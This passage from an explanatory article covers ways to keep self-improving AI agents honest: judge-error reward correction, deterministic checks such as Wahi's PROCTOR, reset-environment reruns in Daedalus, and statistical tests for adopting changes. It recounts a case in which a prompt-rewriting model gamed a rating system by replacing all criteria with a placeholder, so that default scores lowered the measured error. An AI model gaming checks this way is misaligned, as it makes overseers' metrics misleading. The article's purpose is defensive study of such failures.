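A plain count would miss the second agent's narrow focus. Hill numbers are also easier to interpret than entropy. The human potion players' average entropy of 1.67 corresponds to 5.3 equally popular potions, while GPT-5's average of 0.12 corresponds to 1.1. The Vendi score extends the $q=1$ Hill number to items that partly resemble one another.

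Hill numbers are reliable only if the goals are sorted well into kinds. Sorting by wording would count rephrased versions of the same goal as different kinds, a problem shared by the measures of repetition used on invented maths questions, so the auditors should group goals by the skill they require. They should also compare samples of equal size, because a larger sample will usually contain more rare kinds.

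### Corrected rewards, fixed rules and fresh runs

An audit finds mistakes after they have happened. Designers can also build some protection into the agent's loop.

One method applies the audit's correction to every verdict during training. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, replace the judge's verdict $v$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with the reward

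$$r=\frac{v-f}{1-m-f}.$$

If both error rates are 9%, a pass scores 1.11 and a fail scores −0.11. Over many attempts, real successes then average 1 and real failures average 0. But the agent still gets 1.11 for each false positive.

Sumyk and Kosovan trained an agent that controls a computer through its screen, using a small vision-language model to judge the final screenshot. With a separate copy of the agent for each of three operating systems, average success on three benchmarks rose from 23.3% to 30.8% when they used the judge's raw verdicts, and to 35.9% when they corrected the verdicts for the judge's error rates. It isn't clear why the correction helped. For each copy, it subtracts one constant from every reward and divides the result by another, which doesn't change which behaviour earns the most. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge this but note that the scale of the rewards can affect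 how stable training is in practice. When they trained one agent on all three systems, the correction did change the balance between rewards, because the judge's error rates differed between systems, yet it added only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for the separate copies. They give one figure per setting, so chance may account for part of the gain.

The correction needs labelled tasks to estimate the judge's errors, and Sumyk and Kosovan set aside 2,520 for this, a third of those they had written. The estimates can go out of date as the agent's behaviour changes. The correction also works badly with a weak judge. For the strong judge of the signup page, a pass would earn 2.7 and a fail −1.8, so a single wrong verdict would have a large effect on training. Two average error rates also cannot correct a judge whose mistakes follow a pattern.

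Fixed rules can prevent some of these failures. Wahi describes a system in which one language model rated code quality from 1 to 5, and another rewrote the rater's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. The second model replaced all the rating criteria with a placeholder. The rater then wrote text that contained no ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for each missing rating. Because 3 was close to the typical reference score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty instructions.

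A simple rule that rejects any response without ratings would have prevented this. Wahi's later system, PROCTOR, rejects any change that fails such a deterministic check, whatever the language-model judge's verdict. The model that proposes a change also can't apply it. If a change passes both the checks and the judge, the system tries it out and keeps it only if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall. That last condition alone wouldn't have stopped the placeholder, because the measured score improved.

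The main drawback of fixed rules is that someone has to think of them first. A limit on page size might have blocked the banner that lost the website 23 signups, but only if someone already knew that page size mattered. No simple rule can decide whether a new instruction captures a general principle or only fits one example, so Wahi still uses a language model for such questions. A check against stored answers also depends on those answers being correct. In one of his test sets, a corrupted label led the system to delete correct compliance rules. His evidence is a field report from ten test sets with 9 to 100 cases each, not a controlled comparison.

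Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Daedalus*, use fresh runs, which guard against luck, to decide which lessons an agent should remember. One model explores a software environment and invents tasks, another attempts them, and a language-model judge scores each attempt. After a failure, a further model writes advice. The system stores the advice only if the solver then succeeds three times in a row, each time from a reset environment. It gives up on a task after eight failures in total.

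Suppose the advice is useless, and the solver succeeds 30% of the time by luck. After a first failure, a rule that required one success would accept useless advice on about 92% of tasks. Requiring three in a row lowers this to about 17%. The stored advice raised the agent's success rate by 15.9 percentage points on one benchmark, 10.0 on another, and 4.3 on a third, though the 4.3-point gain is within the variation between runs.

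Fresh runs, like repeated votes, don't help when the judge makes the same mistake each time. They also require an environment that designers can reset, which rules out work that sends real emails or spends real money.

The number of fresh runs needed depends on how small an improvement the designers want to confirm. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and code. The researchers propose adopting a change only if tests show, after allowing for chance, that gains on tasks the agent used to fail outweigh possible losses on tasks it used to pass. In an experiment with data-science problems, each decision used 48 tasks, and only 2 of 288 proposed changes met this standard.

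The researchers then ran the agents three more times on each task in a separate set. Between 26% and 39% of the changes met the target for gains and losses, depending on how the agent had generated them. The target allowed quite large losses, so not all of these changes were improvements. But the extra runs supported a gain of at least 5.6 percentage points for one change that the system had rejected, so strict testing can also discard changes that work.

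Confirming an improvement takes more runs as the agent gets better, because the remaining improvements become smaller and harder to distinguish from chance. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the minimum number of runs needed grows in inverse proportion to the gap between the agent's score and a perfect one, so it doubles each time the agent halves that gap.
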